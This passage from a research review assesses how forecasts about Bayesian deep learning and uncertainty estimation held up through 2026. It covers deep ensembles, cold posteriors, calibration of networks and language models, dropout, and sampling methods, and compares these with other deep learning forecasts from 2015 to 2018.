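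It is also unclear whether ensembles work for the reason Bayesian researchers gave. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) split an ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the disagreement between them. They measured uncertainty as 1 − Σp², summed over the probabilities of all the classes. If one network gives a 90% chance of a tumour and another gives 50%, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble averages the two predictions to 70%, which has an uncertainty of 0.42, so disagreement contributes the remaining 0.08.

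On the Bayesian account, the networks in an ensemble should disagree more about unfamiliar images, where the training data constrain them less. They did, but only because each network's own predictions were also less certain. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images for which the individual networks' predictions were equally uncertain, the networks disagreed about equally on both. A single larger network also matched an ensemble of four smaller ones, and it improved on much the same images as the ensemble did.

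Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the width of their networks did not help with moderately or severely damaged inputs, so a larger network isn't always a substitute for an ensemble. But Abe and colleagues tested many more designs. If one larger network often gives the same benefits, engineers have little reason to maintain several, especially when their hardware and software are designed to train a single setting of the weights. Ensembles did work, so the forecasters' mistake was mainly that they didn't foresee a simpler alternative.

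### Better posteriors and better predictions

If cheap approximations were disappointing, a closer approximation to the posterior might have done better. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested this with a careful sampling method and an adjustable temperature, T:

p_T(θ|D) ∝ (p(D|θ) p(θ))^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the best settings as if each observation had occurred 1/T times. For the coin that landed heads three times, setting T = 1/10 has the same effect as observing 30 heads and raises the predicted chance of heads from 4/5 to 31/32. As T approaches zero, the posterior shrinks to a point estimate.

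Cooling exaggerates the evidence, so if the prior and likelihood are right, it should make predictions worse on average. Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling improved predictions on two tasks, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and judging whether film reviews were positive. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the usual way. The best temperatures were below 0.1 for the photographs and between about 0.01 and 0.2 for the reviews. They called this the cold posterior effect.

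Wenzel and colleagues then looked for the cause. On small artificial problems where the prior was correct by construction, their sampler gave the best predictions at T = 1, as expected in theory, so the sampler was probably not the cause. The prior seemed a more likely one. When they drew random networks from it, a typical network put almost all the photographs into the same few classes. But making the prior wider or narrower did not remove the effect, and the effect was stronger in larger networks. Many earlier papers had also used cooled posteriors, some by mistake, and Wenzel and colleagues knew of none that had reported good results at T = 1.

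Their sampler still used approximations, such as using a small batch of data at each step. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) avoided these with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a setting of the weights as the position of a particle. The method gives the particle a random push, lets it slide across a landscape where more probable settings lie lower, and usually records where it ends up.

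For CIFAR-10, the researchers used 512 of Google's AI chips and kept 720 settings. Each setting took about 70,000 steps, and every step used all 40,960 training photographs. The total computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with the 200 passes Wenzel and colleagues used to train their ordinary network for the same task.

On ordinary test data, Bayesian averaging over the sampled networks at T = 1 gave better accuracy and log-likelihood than a single network or a large deep ensemble, for both photographs and film reviews. Deep ensembles came closer to the sampled posterior's predictions than standard variational inference did, even though Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had introduced them as non-Bayesian.

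On corrupted photographs, though, the sampled posterior did worst of all the methods tested. With heavy corruption, even a single ordinary network beat it. This was a more serious failure than the heavy computation it required, because handling unfamiliar inputs was supposed to be a main strength of Bayesian methods.

Izmailov, Wilson and two colleagues offered an explanation in a follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). Suppose a corner pixel is black in every training image. The weights attached to it have no effect during training, so their posterior is as wide as their prior. If noise brightens that pixel in a new image, those random weights disturb the prediction. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks them towards zero, so the noise has little effect. The Bayesian calculation is correct here, but its prior is poorly suited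 to new images.

Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, in which a network trains on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each photograph. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel's code, the effect disappeared. The usual formula leaves out some evidence that the augmented copies add, and cooling may partly correct for this. Augmentation can't explain the effect on film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues had not augmented them. But the two teams used different priors for the reviews, with a variance of 1 in Wenzel's experiment and 1/40 in Izmailov's.

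Later studies found more than one cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation alone, with data augmentation alone, and with the prior alone. Curation means keeping only images with clear labels in a data set, which makes each label stronger evidence than the likelihood assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), the effect occurs only when the Bayesian model underfits, meaning it does not fit the data closely enough. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) attribute much of the effect to augmentation and to the choice of likelihood for classification.

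These explanations support Bayes' rule but not the forecast. Bayes' rule gives the best average predictions only if the prior and the likelihood describe the problem well, and researchers did not know how to choose them for neural networks. Engineers can tune ordinary training by trial and error on held-out data. They can tune the temperature the same way, but the result is then no longer the posterior the theory recommends.

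### Calibration of ordinary networks

Ghahramani, Gal and Kendall all warned that ordinary networks could be confidently wrong. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues confirmed the problem for image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Newer networks' confidence was well above their accuracy, whereas a small network from the 1990s was fairly well calibrated. One reason was that training kept raising the probabilities of the right answers on the training images after accuracy on new images had stopped improving.

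They also showed that a simple fix works without a posterior. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature. Engineers choose the number that gives the best log-likelihood on data held back from training. (This temperature applies to the scores, not to the posterior.) Suppose a two-class network is 95% confident whenever one score exceeds the other by 3, but is right in only 82% of those cases. Dividing the scores by 2 reduces the difference to 1.5 and the confidence to 82%. The same class still has the higher score, so accuracy does not change.

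Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well on data similar to the training data, but that calibration error rose significantly as they damaged the images. Ensembles and dropout stayed better calibrated. When the researchers scrambled some of the records in the advert data, temperature scaling was worse than no correction. Good calibration therefore doesn't always require averaging over several networks, contrary to what the Bayesian researchers may have thought, but they were right that it is harder to achieve on unfamiliar data.

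Language models learn to predict text with a proper scoring rule, and they train on so much text that they have less opportunity to become overconfident by memorising it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* from 2023 tested calibration on multiple-choice exam questions. The expected calibration error was 0.7% after the initial training on text and 7.4% after further training, which included reinforcement learning.

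A simple case shows how reinforcement learning can cause this. Suppose a model can't tell whether the answer to a type of question is A or B, and A is right 60% of the time. Training on text teaches the model to give A a probability of 60%. If developers instead give a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, always choosing A maximizes the model's expected reward. A penalty for moving away from the original probabilities limits this, but with a strength β of 0.1, the optimal probability for A is still 92%.

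Chat models can also state their confidence in words. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, a 2024 paper by Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI, tested this with short factual questions. The models consistently overstated their confidence, although larger models did better than smaller ones. A different error appeared in the 2026 protein experiment by Filbry and colleagues, where models that did not reason in writing gave the true answer much too low a probability.

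The assumption that ordinary networks would stay badly calibrated was wrong for familiar data and for language models before reinforcement learning, but it still holds for some unfamiliar inputs and some models after reinforcement learning. The Bayesian researchers blamed overconfidence on ignoring uncertainty about the weights. But reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident because developers reward something other than accurate probabilities, and a posterior over the weights would not change what they reward.

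### Scarce data and dropout

Averaging over a posterior should help most when the data leave the weights uncertain. Zhu and colleagues expected models to grow faster than the useful information in the data. But language model developers found far more data than researchers in the 2010s were used to. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By contrast, CIFAR-10, used in many of the Bayesian experiments, has 50,000 training images.

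Developers usually show a language model most of its training text only once or a few times. On the first pass, the model is learning from text it has not seen before, so it has little opportunity to overfit. This weakens the main argument that Zhu and colleagues gave for Bayesian methods. Their forecast failed on a strong reading, because very large models predict well without posterior averaging. But developers still commonly penalise large weights, which has a Bayesian interpretation, so the forecast held on a weaker reading.

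Even when Wenzel and colleagues repeated their tests with smaller training sets, the results did not always favour a posterior. For photographs, the posterior's predictions got worse gradually, while the point estimate's log-likelihood got much worse. For film reviews, the posterior's predictions worsened more than the point estimate's. Data could become scarce again if developers run out of new text and have to repeat what they have, which would strengthen the case for averaging.

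Engineers had used dropout to prevent overfitting, so plentiful data removed much of the reason for it. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that developers of large language models no longer use dropout in initial training. In the paper's experiments, models of up to 1.4 billion parameters did better on later tests when they were initially trained without it.

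That undermines Gal's claim that many deep learning systems already performed approximate Bayesian inference. On a weak reading, the claim reasonably described 2016, when dropout was common, but it does not describe the initial training of today's large language models. A stronger reading also requires that deployed systems used the resulting uncertainty, and in early 2020 Wenzel and colleagues knew of no publicised use of Bayesian neural networks in industry.

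Gal thought Bayesian methods had not caught on because they were impractical. That explanation also looks incomplete, because companies do not seem to have rushed to adopt even his own easy method. Having to run a network many times for each prediction may have put some off, but demand for uncertainty estimates was probably also weaker than he thought. The retina results showed that the method was useful where a doctor could take over the uncertain cases, so the failure was in Gal's forecast rather than his method.

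### Sampling methods in 2026

Sampling has become much faster since Izmailov's experiment. Newer methods first train several networks in the usual way, which can be done in parallel, and then sample settings near those of each network. Sommer and Rügamer report that the sampling now takes about as long as the initial training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. On a small table of data, sampling around one network predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time.

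They also collected results for larger networks from papers published in 2025 and 2026.

| Network and task | Sampled parameters | Compared with | Result for sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, photographs | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | Accuracy 91% against 90%; log-likelihood −0.26 against −0.30 |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 22 million | Deep ensemble | Accuracy tied at 77%; log-likelihood −0.77 against −0.99 |
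| Wide convolutional network, photographs | 73 million | One network with weights averaged during training | Negative log-likelihood 0.31 against 0.56; calibration error 0.005 against 0.014 |
| Llama 3, text | 218 million out of 8 billion | Ordinary fine-tuning | Detection of unfamiliar text 0.95 against 0.80; loss on English text 4.40 against 4.20 |

For the vision transformer, the better log-likelihood means the typical (geometric average) probability of the right answer rose from about 37% to 46%, but its accuracy did not improve. The detection score for Llama 3 is the probability that the method assigns higher uncertainty to a randomly chosen unfamiliar text than to a randomly chosen familiar one. Sampling improved this score a lot, but it also raised the model's loss on English text by 0.2, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 18%.

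This is real progress, but Sommer and Rügamer chose the examples to support their case, and the first two come from Sommer's own research. The Llama experiment also has no deep ensemble for comparison, so it doesn't show whether sampling works better than the simplest way of averaging.

Wang and Yeung's forecast that systems with Bayesian neural networks would become more scalable has held in the weak sense that they scale better than before. It has failed if it meant that they would reach the size of leading networks. The largest network in the table with all its parameters sampled has 73 million parameters, while the largest language model in the 2026 coin experiments by Li, Wu and colleagues has 397 billion, more than 5,000 times as many.

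Making predictions also takes more computation, because each sampled setting has to make its own prediction. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as running an ordinary network. They hope to compress many samples into a few good ones. They also argue that companies that can train the largest models could afford to store several copies, but storage is a small part of the problem if every answer requires running all of them.

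For language models, they suggest sampling only a small set of added or selected weights, as in the Llama experiment. They acknowledge that the benefits for open-ended writing are still unclear and see more promise in tasks with a definite answer, such as sorting medical cases by urgency. In the Llama experiment, the other 7.8 billion parameters, about 97%, each kept a single value, so the posterior covered only a small part of what the model had learned.

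## What the researchers did and said afterwards

Researchers in Bayesian deep learning now widely admit that it has had little practical effect. But many still work on it, and since 2024 some have published new predictions that closely resemble the old ones.

### Publication counts

By 2018, neural networks had overtaken Bayesian networks, one family of probabilistic methods, in research papers. In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) searched the abstracts of every paper in the artificial intelligence section of a large online archive. Neural networks, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and evolutionary algorithms competed steadily through the 1990s and 2000s, but neural networks became dominant after the ImageNet result of 2012.

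The Bayesian networks in this count are graphical models, the kind that Wang and Yeung wanted to combine with deep learning. A paper about a neural network with a distribution over its weights would probably have counted as a neural network paper, so the count can't show whether Bayesian deep learning grew or shrank.

Shares of papers are also misleading when a field grows quickly. If Bayesian papers go from 100 out of 1,000 to 500 out of 20,000, their share falls from 10% to 2.5% although there are five times as many. Neither the share nor the number of papers measures what engineers use. Past trends are also a weak guide to the future. Hao noted that a different technique had dominated each decade and suggested that the era of deep learning might soon end, but the leading AI systems of 2026 are still deep networks.

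Other signs suggest that research interest grew without much adoption. In 2023 Arbel and colleagues described a recent surge of interest in Bayesian deep learning that had produced several review articles. In *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (2024), Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues called mainstream adoption "sluggish". A doctoral thesis from the same year, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, starts from the problem that maximum likelihood works with modern networks and data sets, but "Bayesian inference does not". Gal had tried to solve the same problem in his thesis eight years earlier.

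### Where the advocates went

Gal and Ghahramani helped organise the first workshop on Bayesian deep learning at NIPS, in 2016. The series ran until 2021, and researchers in the area still hold an annual symposium on approximate Bayesian inference. The end of one workshop series is weak evidence of decline, because organisers move on and topics get new names.

Uber's AI laboratory released Pyro, a probabilistic programming language, in 2017. The company closed the laboratory in May 2020, when it cut thousands of jobs during the pandemic. The closure is weak evidence about Bayesian methods, since Uber was cutting costs across the company and the laboratory also did other kinds of research.

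Ghahramani left Uber for Google and is now a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, according to his MIT Technology Review speaker biography, *Zoubin Ghahramani*. At least one leading AI company therefore has a senior executive with deep expertise in Bayesian methods, which makes it harder to argue that such companies train point estimates because nobody there knows the alternative.

In August 2026 Ghahramani was the guest on *The mathematics of AI uncertainty*, an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. In the episode description on moon.fm (2026), the producers suggest that today's AI lacks self-doubt and ask whether better handling of uncertainty is one of the missing pieces. This is not Ghahramani's own verdict on his 2015 forecast, but his employer would be unlikely to describe uncertainty this way if its leading models already maintained good posterior distributions.

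Gal continued to work on uncertainty but changed his methods. In 2024 he and three colleagues, including his former student Sebastian Farquhar, published *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* in *Nature*. Their method is to put the same question to a language model several times and group the answers by meaning. The entropy is zero if ten answers all name the same city in different words, and one bit if five name one city and five name another, in which case the answer may be made up. The method provides some of what Gal wanted in 2016, a warning that a model's answer may be unreliable, but it needs only one setting of the weights.

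Philipp Hennig, who teaches a course on probabilistic machine learning in Tübingen, said in 2024 that several valuable topics were no longer widely taught. One was Bayesian nonparametrics, the study of models with an effectively infinite number of parameters. Ghahramani had relied on these models in 2015.

### An exchange in 2022

Marius Hobbhahn began a PhD in Bayesian machine learning, supervised by Hennig, because he thought it would help make AI safe. In January 2022 he explained in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?* (Hobbhahn, 2022), why he had changed his mind. He wrote that the most consequential AI would probably come from very large neural networks, and that making these Bayesian usually took a lot of computation. In his roughly one year of experience, the uncertainty estimates weren't very good either. As a result, the Bayesian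 version of a new method usually arrived years after the original, too late for safety-critical uses.

Hobbhahn also doubted that measuring uncertainty mattered much for alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A good estimate of how wrong a system's goals are does not correct them. A commenter named Vanessa disagreed, pointing out that some proposed safety methods rely on confidence thresholds to avoid catastrophic errors. A system that uses such a threshold needs trustworthy probabilities even if its goals are right.

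Farquhar replied that he had started his own PhD with the same reasoning and shared the doubts, but he gave reasons to continue. Large language models were remarkable, but another technique had looked just as remarkable before them, and he had a hunch that more of the same would not lead to human-level AI. He also thought that probability theory describes the correct way to learn from evidence, so studying approximations to it should help explain how AI systems generalise wrongly. He added that statistics would stay useful for a career whatever happened, and that safety research needed people with different backgrounds.

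Mark van der Wilk, another Bayesian researcher, agreed that Bayesian inference "doesn't seem to be that useful right now", but his explanation differed from Gal's. He said researchers were testing Bayesian methods on problems with plenty of data, a single round of training and no decisions to make, where deep learning already worked and uncertainty hardly mattered. He argued that progress in AI was coming from new ways to pose problems, such as training on huge collections of text, and that people who pose a new problem choose the easiest tool. He also thought that the available approximations to Bayesian inference did not work very well.

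Van der Wilk continued because he expected Bayesian inference to give deep learning new abilities in the long term, not only better uncertainty estimates. He accepted that he might be wrong, but thought someone should explore the direction while large companies worked on large models. This is a reasonable way to divide up research, but his decision to stay is weak evidence of how likely success was, because a small chance of a large benefit could justify it.

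Hobbhahn, Farquhar and van der Wilk agreed about the state of the field but disagreed about its prospects. So far, Hobbhahn's expectation has held up better than Farquhar's hunch, since large neural networks have kept improving and Bayesian versions remain far smaller. Their later career choices fit what they wrote. Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Farquhar moved to safety research at Google DeepMind. Van der Wilk stayed in the field and helped organise the most candid review of it by its own researchers.

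### The Dagstuhl seminar

That review took place in November 2024, when 38 researchers spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Ghahramani was one of the four organisers, though he is not on the list of participants. Fortuin, Khan and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI* that Bayesian deep learning methods often "underdeliver in terms of real-world impact". They blamed the difficulty of computing posteriors, a shortage of flexible priors, poor benchmarks, and researchers who expected too much of Bayesian methods and overlooked simpler ones.

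Conformal prediction is one of the simpler methods. Suppose a temperature forecaster has made 99 forecasts on data held back from training, and the 90th smallest error is 4°C. A range of 4°C either side of the next forecast will then contain the true temperature at least 90% of the time, however the forecaster works. The guarantee assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, so it can fail if the climate changes. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer Bayesian methods, which can model such changes. Bayesian forecasts can still be unreliable if they model the change badly.

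Participants at Dagstuhl acknowledged that other methods can sometimes provide uncertainty estimates too, a large concession because these estimates were the main benefit that Ghahramani, Gal and Kendall had promised. The participants saw the ability to update on new data as a more distinctive advantage. For example, someone who has seen three heads in three coin tosses and kept the posterior can update it after a fourth toss and get the same answer as if they had started again with all four. If they had kept only their best estimate of the chance of heads, they couldn't tell how far a tail should move it.

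The participants also debated three deliberately provocative claims. The first was that Bayes' theorem is "broken" for making predictions with large models. Supporters of the claim argued that the theorem is meant for beliefs about real things, and that nobody has beliefs about the millionth weight of a neural network. Opponents replied that the theorem applies to any model and blamed the failures on poor approximations. They accepted that its benefits may shrink as the amount of data grows, but thought it still useful for adapting a trained model to a small data set. The debate ended without a consensus.

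The second debate was about whether anyone could build a prior for a neural network that they believed. Some participants wanted to put the prior on the functions a network computes, since an expert may know that an output should vary smoothly without knowing anything about individual weights. Others doubted that subjective priors on neural networks had a sound mathematical basis. The question matters because a more accurate posterior is of little use if nobody believes the prior behind it. Izmailov's experiments on corrupted photographs had already shown how this can cause problems.

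The third claim was that Bayes is "useless if we cannot scale to LLMs" (large language models). Opponents of this claim pointed to scientific experiments and clinical trials, where data are scarce and someone has to decide what to do next. That is a good defence of the methods, supported by the successes of Bayesian optimisation and drug dosing, but not of the prediction that they would be central to AI.

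Some of the talks were more radical than the debates. Laurence Aitchison argued that maximum likelihood training is equivalent to Bayesian averaging if the model sees each example only once, so developers don't need a special Bayesian method for the initial training of language models. Even if Aitchison is right, the trained model has no separate measure of its epistemic uncertainty. Eric Nalisnick reported that treating a whole network as uncertain had no measurable benefit over treating only a small part of it that way, and questioned whether a fully Bayesian network could ever have an advantage.

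Yingzhen Li made a new forecast. Practitioners believed that Bayesian neural networks always take more computation than ordinary ones, and she said this would stop being true "in the near future". She had an example that needed less time and memory in theory, but had not yet achieved the time saving on graphics processors. Eighteen months later, Li and 29 other signatories of a paper called Bayesian language models "prohibitively expensive without major breakthroughs". Her forecast had not come true for the largest networks, though this does not refute it, because it was about neural networks in general.

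The seminar's advice makes later evidence harder to interpret. A working group wanted reviewers of papers and grant applications to look less for flaws and more for potential, and to promote a positive account of the field. The participants also called for benchmarks that are hard for deep learning but suit Bayesian methods. Such benchmarks could help identify where Bayesian methods are worth using, but success on them would be weak evidence about AI in general, because researchers would have chosen the tests expecting that result.

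MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, held a follow-up workshop in October 2025 called *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*. Its announcement repeated, in nearly the same words, the diagnosis that the methods often fall short of expectations. These admissions deserve weight because advocates have little reason to exaggerate their own field's failures. But admitting failure is also a normal way to begin an argument for more research, and both events used it that way.

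### The prediction renewed

Nine months before Dagstuhl, 25 researchers had renewed the prediction in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, and 13 of them later attended the seminar. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues wrote that in a future where deep learning is part of decision-making systems, Bayesian deep learning "emerges as a crucial building block for more mature AI". Like Kendall's 2017 slogan, their title states a need. They conceded more than the earlier advocates had, naming scalability as the main obstacle and acknowledging that few researchers had tried Bayesian approaches to language models.

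Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues opened with an example in which they gave two chatbots the formula for sulphuric acid and asked whether it was osmium tetroxide. Both said yes, one with 100% confidence and the other with 90%. The example shows that chatbots could be confidently wrong, but the researchers did not show that a Bayesian version would have done better. To support their own prediction, they also listed self-driving cars among the areas where Bayesian deep learning "has shown substantial potential", citing the 2017 paper by McAllister and colleagues, which was itself a prediction and had tested no car.

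The 2024 paper's most practical proposal was to treat only part of a model as uncertain, which is a much smaller claim than the title suggests. Developers often adapt a language model by freezing its weights and training a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter. A 4,096 by 4,096 layer has about 16.8 million weights, while a typical adapter for it has about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. Adapters often learn from small data sets, and they are small enough that approximating a posterior over their weights is feasible.

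By May 2026, some of the group had shifted their position further. In the paper on agentic AI that Li signed, Papamarkou and colleagues wrote that language models "need not be explicitly Bayesian" and instead proposed Bayesian reasoning for the program that directs them. Eight of the 30 signatories had also signed the 2024 paper. At least 27 were listed as participants in the Abu Dhabi workshop, so the agentic AI paper appears to have come out of that meeting.

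Papamarkou and colleagues also gave arguments against their own proposal. Developers already direct language models with written instructions and simple rules, and the group knew of little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities limits the results. Reinforcement learning can also produce good decisions without any list of hypotheses. They expected a Bayesian controller to become important as tasks get longer, mistakes get more serious and tools multiply. This forecast again depends on conditions that do not yet fully hold.

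Sommer and Rügamer argued instead for sampling in the same month, calling it "the new future of Bayesian deep learning". They described reliable uncertainty estimates for neural networks as a "long-standing yet unfulfilled promise" and were "absolutely convinced" that sampling could work for large-scale problems. David Rügamer had signed the 2024 position paper and attended Dagstuhl, so within two years signatories of that paper were backing two different remedies. Sommer and Rügamer's main prediction is about which method will win within Bayesian deep learning, and it could come true even if the field stays marginal.

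Griffiths et al. (2024) revived the idea in a third form, arguing that Bayesian models may be uniquely valuable for understanding the behaviour of large, opaque networks. Scientists can describe a network's behaviour in Bayesian terms even if nobody built it that way, so success here would not show that the 2015 forecasts were right.

New evidence explains part of this renewal. Sampling became much faster relative to ordinary training, and Sommer and Rügamer could point to measured gains on networks with tens of millions of parameters. Researchers also gave up the most ambitious part of their claim, moving it from language models to the programs that direct them, because tests had shown that the models do not update their beliefs reliably.

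Advocates also had a habit of moving the claim. Each time experiments went against the methods in one area, they applied it to another that nobody had yet tested thoroughly. This is partly because the 2024 and 2026 papers are position papers, which are written to argue for a view. But the wording did not become less confident to reflect the record. "Needed" in 2024 was as strong as Kendall's "need" in 2017, even though leading systems had done without these methods for seven years.

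Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues proposed a standard that could settle the matter. They wrote that estimating uncertainty should take no more computation than training and running a point estimate, because otherwise the extra computation might be better used on a better ordinary model. Sampling is getting close to that standard in training but is still far from it when the trained model is used.

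## How other predictions from the same years fared

The leaders of deep learning predicted better than the Bayesian researchers did. Most of what they expected in 2015 came true, though often through methods they had not named. Two prominent critiques of deep learning underestimated it about as much as the Bayesian researchers did. Hardly anyone foresaw how much a network could learn by predicting the next word.

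The strong and weak readings of the Bayesian claims concern uncertainty, so other forecasts need two different tests. A forecast passes the strict test if progress came in the way the forecaster described, including through any method they named. It passes the loose test as long as the general direction was right.

### The deep learning review in *Nature*

The issue of *Nature* that carried Ghahramani's review also contained a review of deep learning by three of its pioneers, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015). Most of their forecasts are in a short closing section, which does not mention Bayesian inference.

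In their 2015 review "Deep learning", Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton expected unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data, to become "far more important in the longer term". Recent successes had come from labelled data such as the ImageNet photographs, but they argued that people and animals learn mostly by observing the world, without being told the name of every object. Language models have proved them right. The next word in ordinary text serves as the label, so developers can train on trillions of words without paying anyone to label them. But none of the eight works they cited for this forecast was about next-word prediction, which they discussed elsewhere in the review, mainly as a way to learn useful representations of words.

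Their forecast about language came closest to having a deadline. They wrote that deep learning was "poised to make a large impact over the next few years" on natural language understanding. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and later advances have been far larger.

They also expected recurrent networks to get much better at reading text once the networks learned to attend selectively to one part at a time. These networks read a sentence word by word and store what they have read in a fixed-length list of numbers, which makes long sentences difficult to handle. With attention, the network can look back at the original words and calculate a weight for each one, so a translator about to produce the English word "cat" can put most of the weight on the French word "chat". Attention became even more important than they predicted. In 2017 researchers at Google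 introduced the transformer, which kept attention and dropped the recurrent network.

The forecast about vision was the clearest miss. LeCun and colleagues expected much of the progress to come from systems that combined convolutional and recurrent networks and used reinforcement learning to choose which parts of an image to look at. Leading vision systems instead processed the whole image at once. Some language models now use a similar approach, cropping and enlarging parts of an image while reasoning about it, but most of the decade's progress did not depend on this. The review also predicted that the networks would learn end to end, and they did.

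Finally, they wrote that major progress in AI would "ultimately" come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning, and that operations on large vectors (lists of numbers) should replace rules for manipulating symbols. Language models that reason before they answer fit the general idea, but they fit the part about symbols less well, because they compute each step with vectors and write the steps out in words, formulas or code, which are all symbolic.

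These authors were advocates of their own methods too. Both of the works they cited for attention in text came from Bengio's group, and their prediction about attention turned out to be one of their best. A researcher's stake in a method is therefore not enough reason to expect the method to fail.

### A broader review and two critiques

Seven weeks later, *Science* published a review of machine learning that treated deep learning as one method among many. It forecast that machine learning would probably become one of the century's most transformative technologies. That looks right so far, but the forecast didn't indicate which methods would matter. The review also expressed hope for systems that analyse data jointly with people, which language models with data tools now do. It expressed hope for systems that keep learning new skills for years as well, but developers of language models still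 usually fix the weights before release and later replace the whole model.

Critics of deep learning made riskier claims. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that to learn as people do, a machine would need causal models of the world, an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology, and the ability to build new concepts from familiar parts. They pointed out that AlphaGo had in effect learned from 100 million or more games, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 in his life.

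They also considered whether much larger data sets, richer tasks and far more computing power might be enough. They sympathised with this hope but were "not sure it is a realistic one". They suspected that adjusting the weights of a fixed network might never produce the right representations, however much data there was. They also thought that work on language would build on the abilities infants acquire first, such as keeping track of objects. AI developed in nearly the opposite order, with language models writing fluent essays while robots still struggled with unfamiliar household objects.

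Lake and colleagues' doubts about scale were mostly wrong about what large networks would be able to do. Language models with a fixed design and weights set by ordinary training can learn some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt. Their complaint about efficiency still stands, since Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, thousands of times more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Lake and colleagues limited their thesis to AI that is meant to learn like a person, so a capable system that learns in some other way doesn't refute it.

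Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was more pessimistic. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he wrote that the technique "may well be approaching a wall" and listed ten weaknesses, most of them qualified with "thus far". He defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, and wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning abstractions from such definitions. He also thought it had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Today's chatbots handle both easily. But he was right that the networks were hard to interpret and that their answers often could not be fully trusted, and both problems remain.

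Marcus also disagreed with the forecast about unsupervised learning. LeCun favoured training networks to predict the next frame of a video, which needs no labels. Marcus thought this useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". Prediction without labels did bring open-ended inference, though it worked for text before video, but Marcus was closer to the truth about interpretability.

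Marcus's remedy was to combine deep learning with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. Something like this has happened, because language models now write and run programs, as Gemini did in the protein experiment. But Marcus called such additions necessary for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of human thought. Researchers do not agree that anyone has built AGI, so this report does not grade the claim.

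| Forecast | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun and colleagues: unsupervised learning will become far more important | Held in a changed form | Held |
| LeCun and colleagues: deep learning will soon have a large impact on language | Held | Held |
| LeCun and colleagues: attention will greatly improve recurrent networks that read text | Held in a changed form | Held |
| LeCun and colleagues: vision will advance through networks that learn where to look | Failed | Held |
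| LeCun and colleagues: major progress will come from joining learned representations to reasoning | Held in a changed form | Held |
| *Science* review: machine learning will be transformative | Too vague to score | Held so far |
| Lake and colleagues: scale may not be enough for human-like learning | Failed for learning from a few examples | Held for efficiency |
| Lake and colleagues: probabilistic methods will play important roles in future AI | Failed | Held |
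| Marcus: deep learning may be approaching a wall | Failed | Failed |
| Marcus: AGI requires other techniques as well | No grade yet | No grade yet |

### Who missed the scaling of language models

LeCun and colleagues came closest to predicting the effect of scale. In their introduction, they expected deep learning to have many more successes because it needs little engineering by hand and can easily use more computation and data. They did not predict that one network trained to continue text would translate, write programs and answer exam questions.

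Even they did not think that scale would be enough. In his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) estimated that computers were probably a million times less powerful than the human brain, a gap equal to 30 years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He added on a slide that "compute power is not the whole story" and that researchers still had to understand the principles of learning. Hinton's doubts were about backpropagation, the method that calculates how to adjust each weight. Marcus reports that Hinton was "deeply suspicious" of it in 2017 because he worried about its dependence on labelled data. Hinton was also promoting an alternative design called capsule networks. Leading systems still use backpropagation, and capsule networks have stayed marginal.

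A few people did expect scale to work, and Lake and colleagues were replying to them. But failing to foresee this was common, so it would be unfair to single out Bayesian researchers for it. Ghahramani had at least put word prediction outside the scope of his review.

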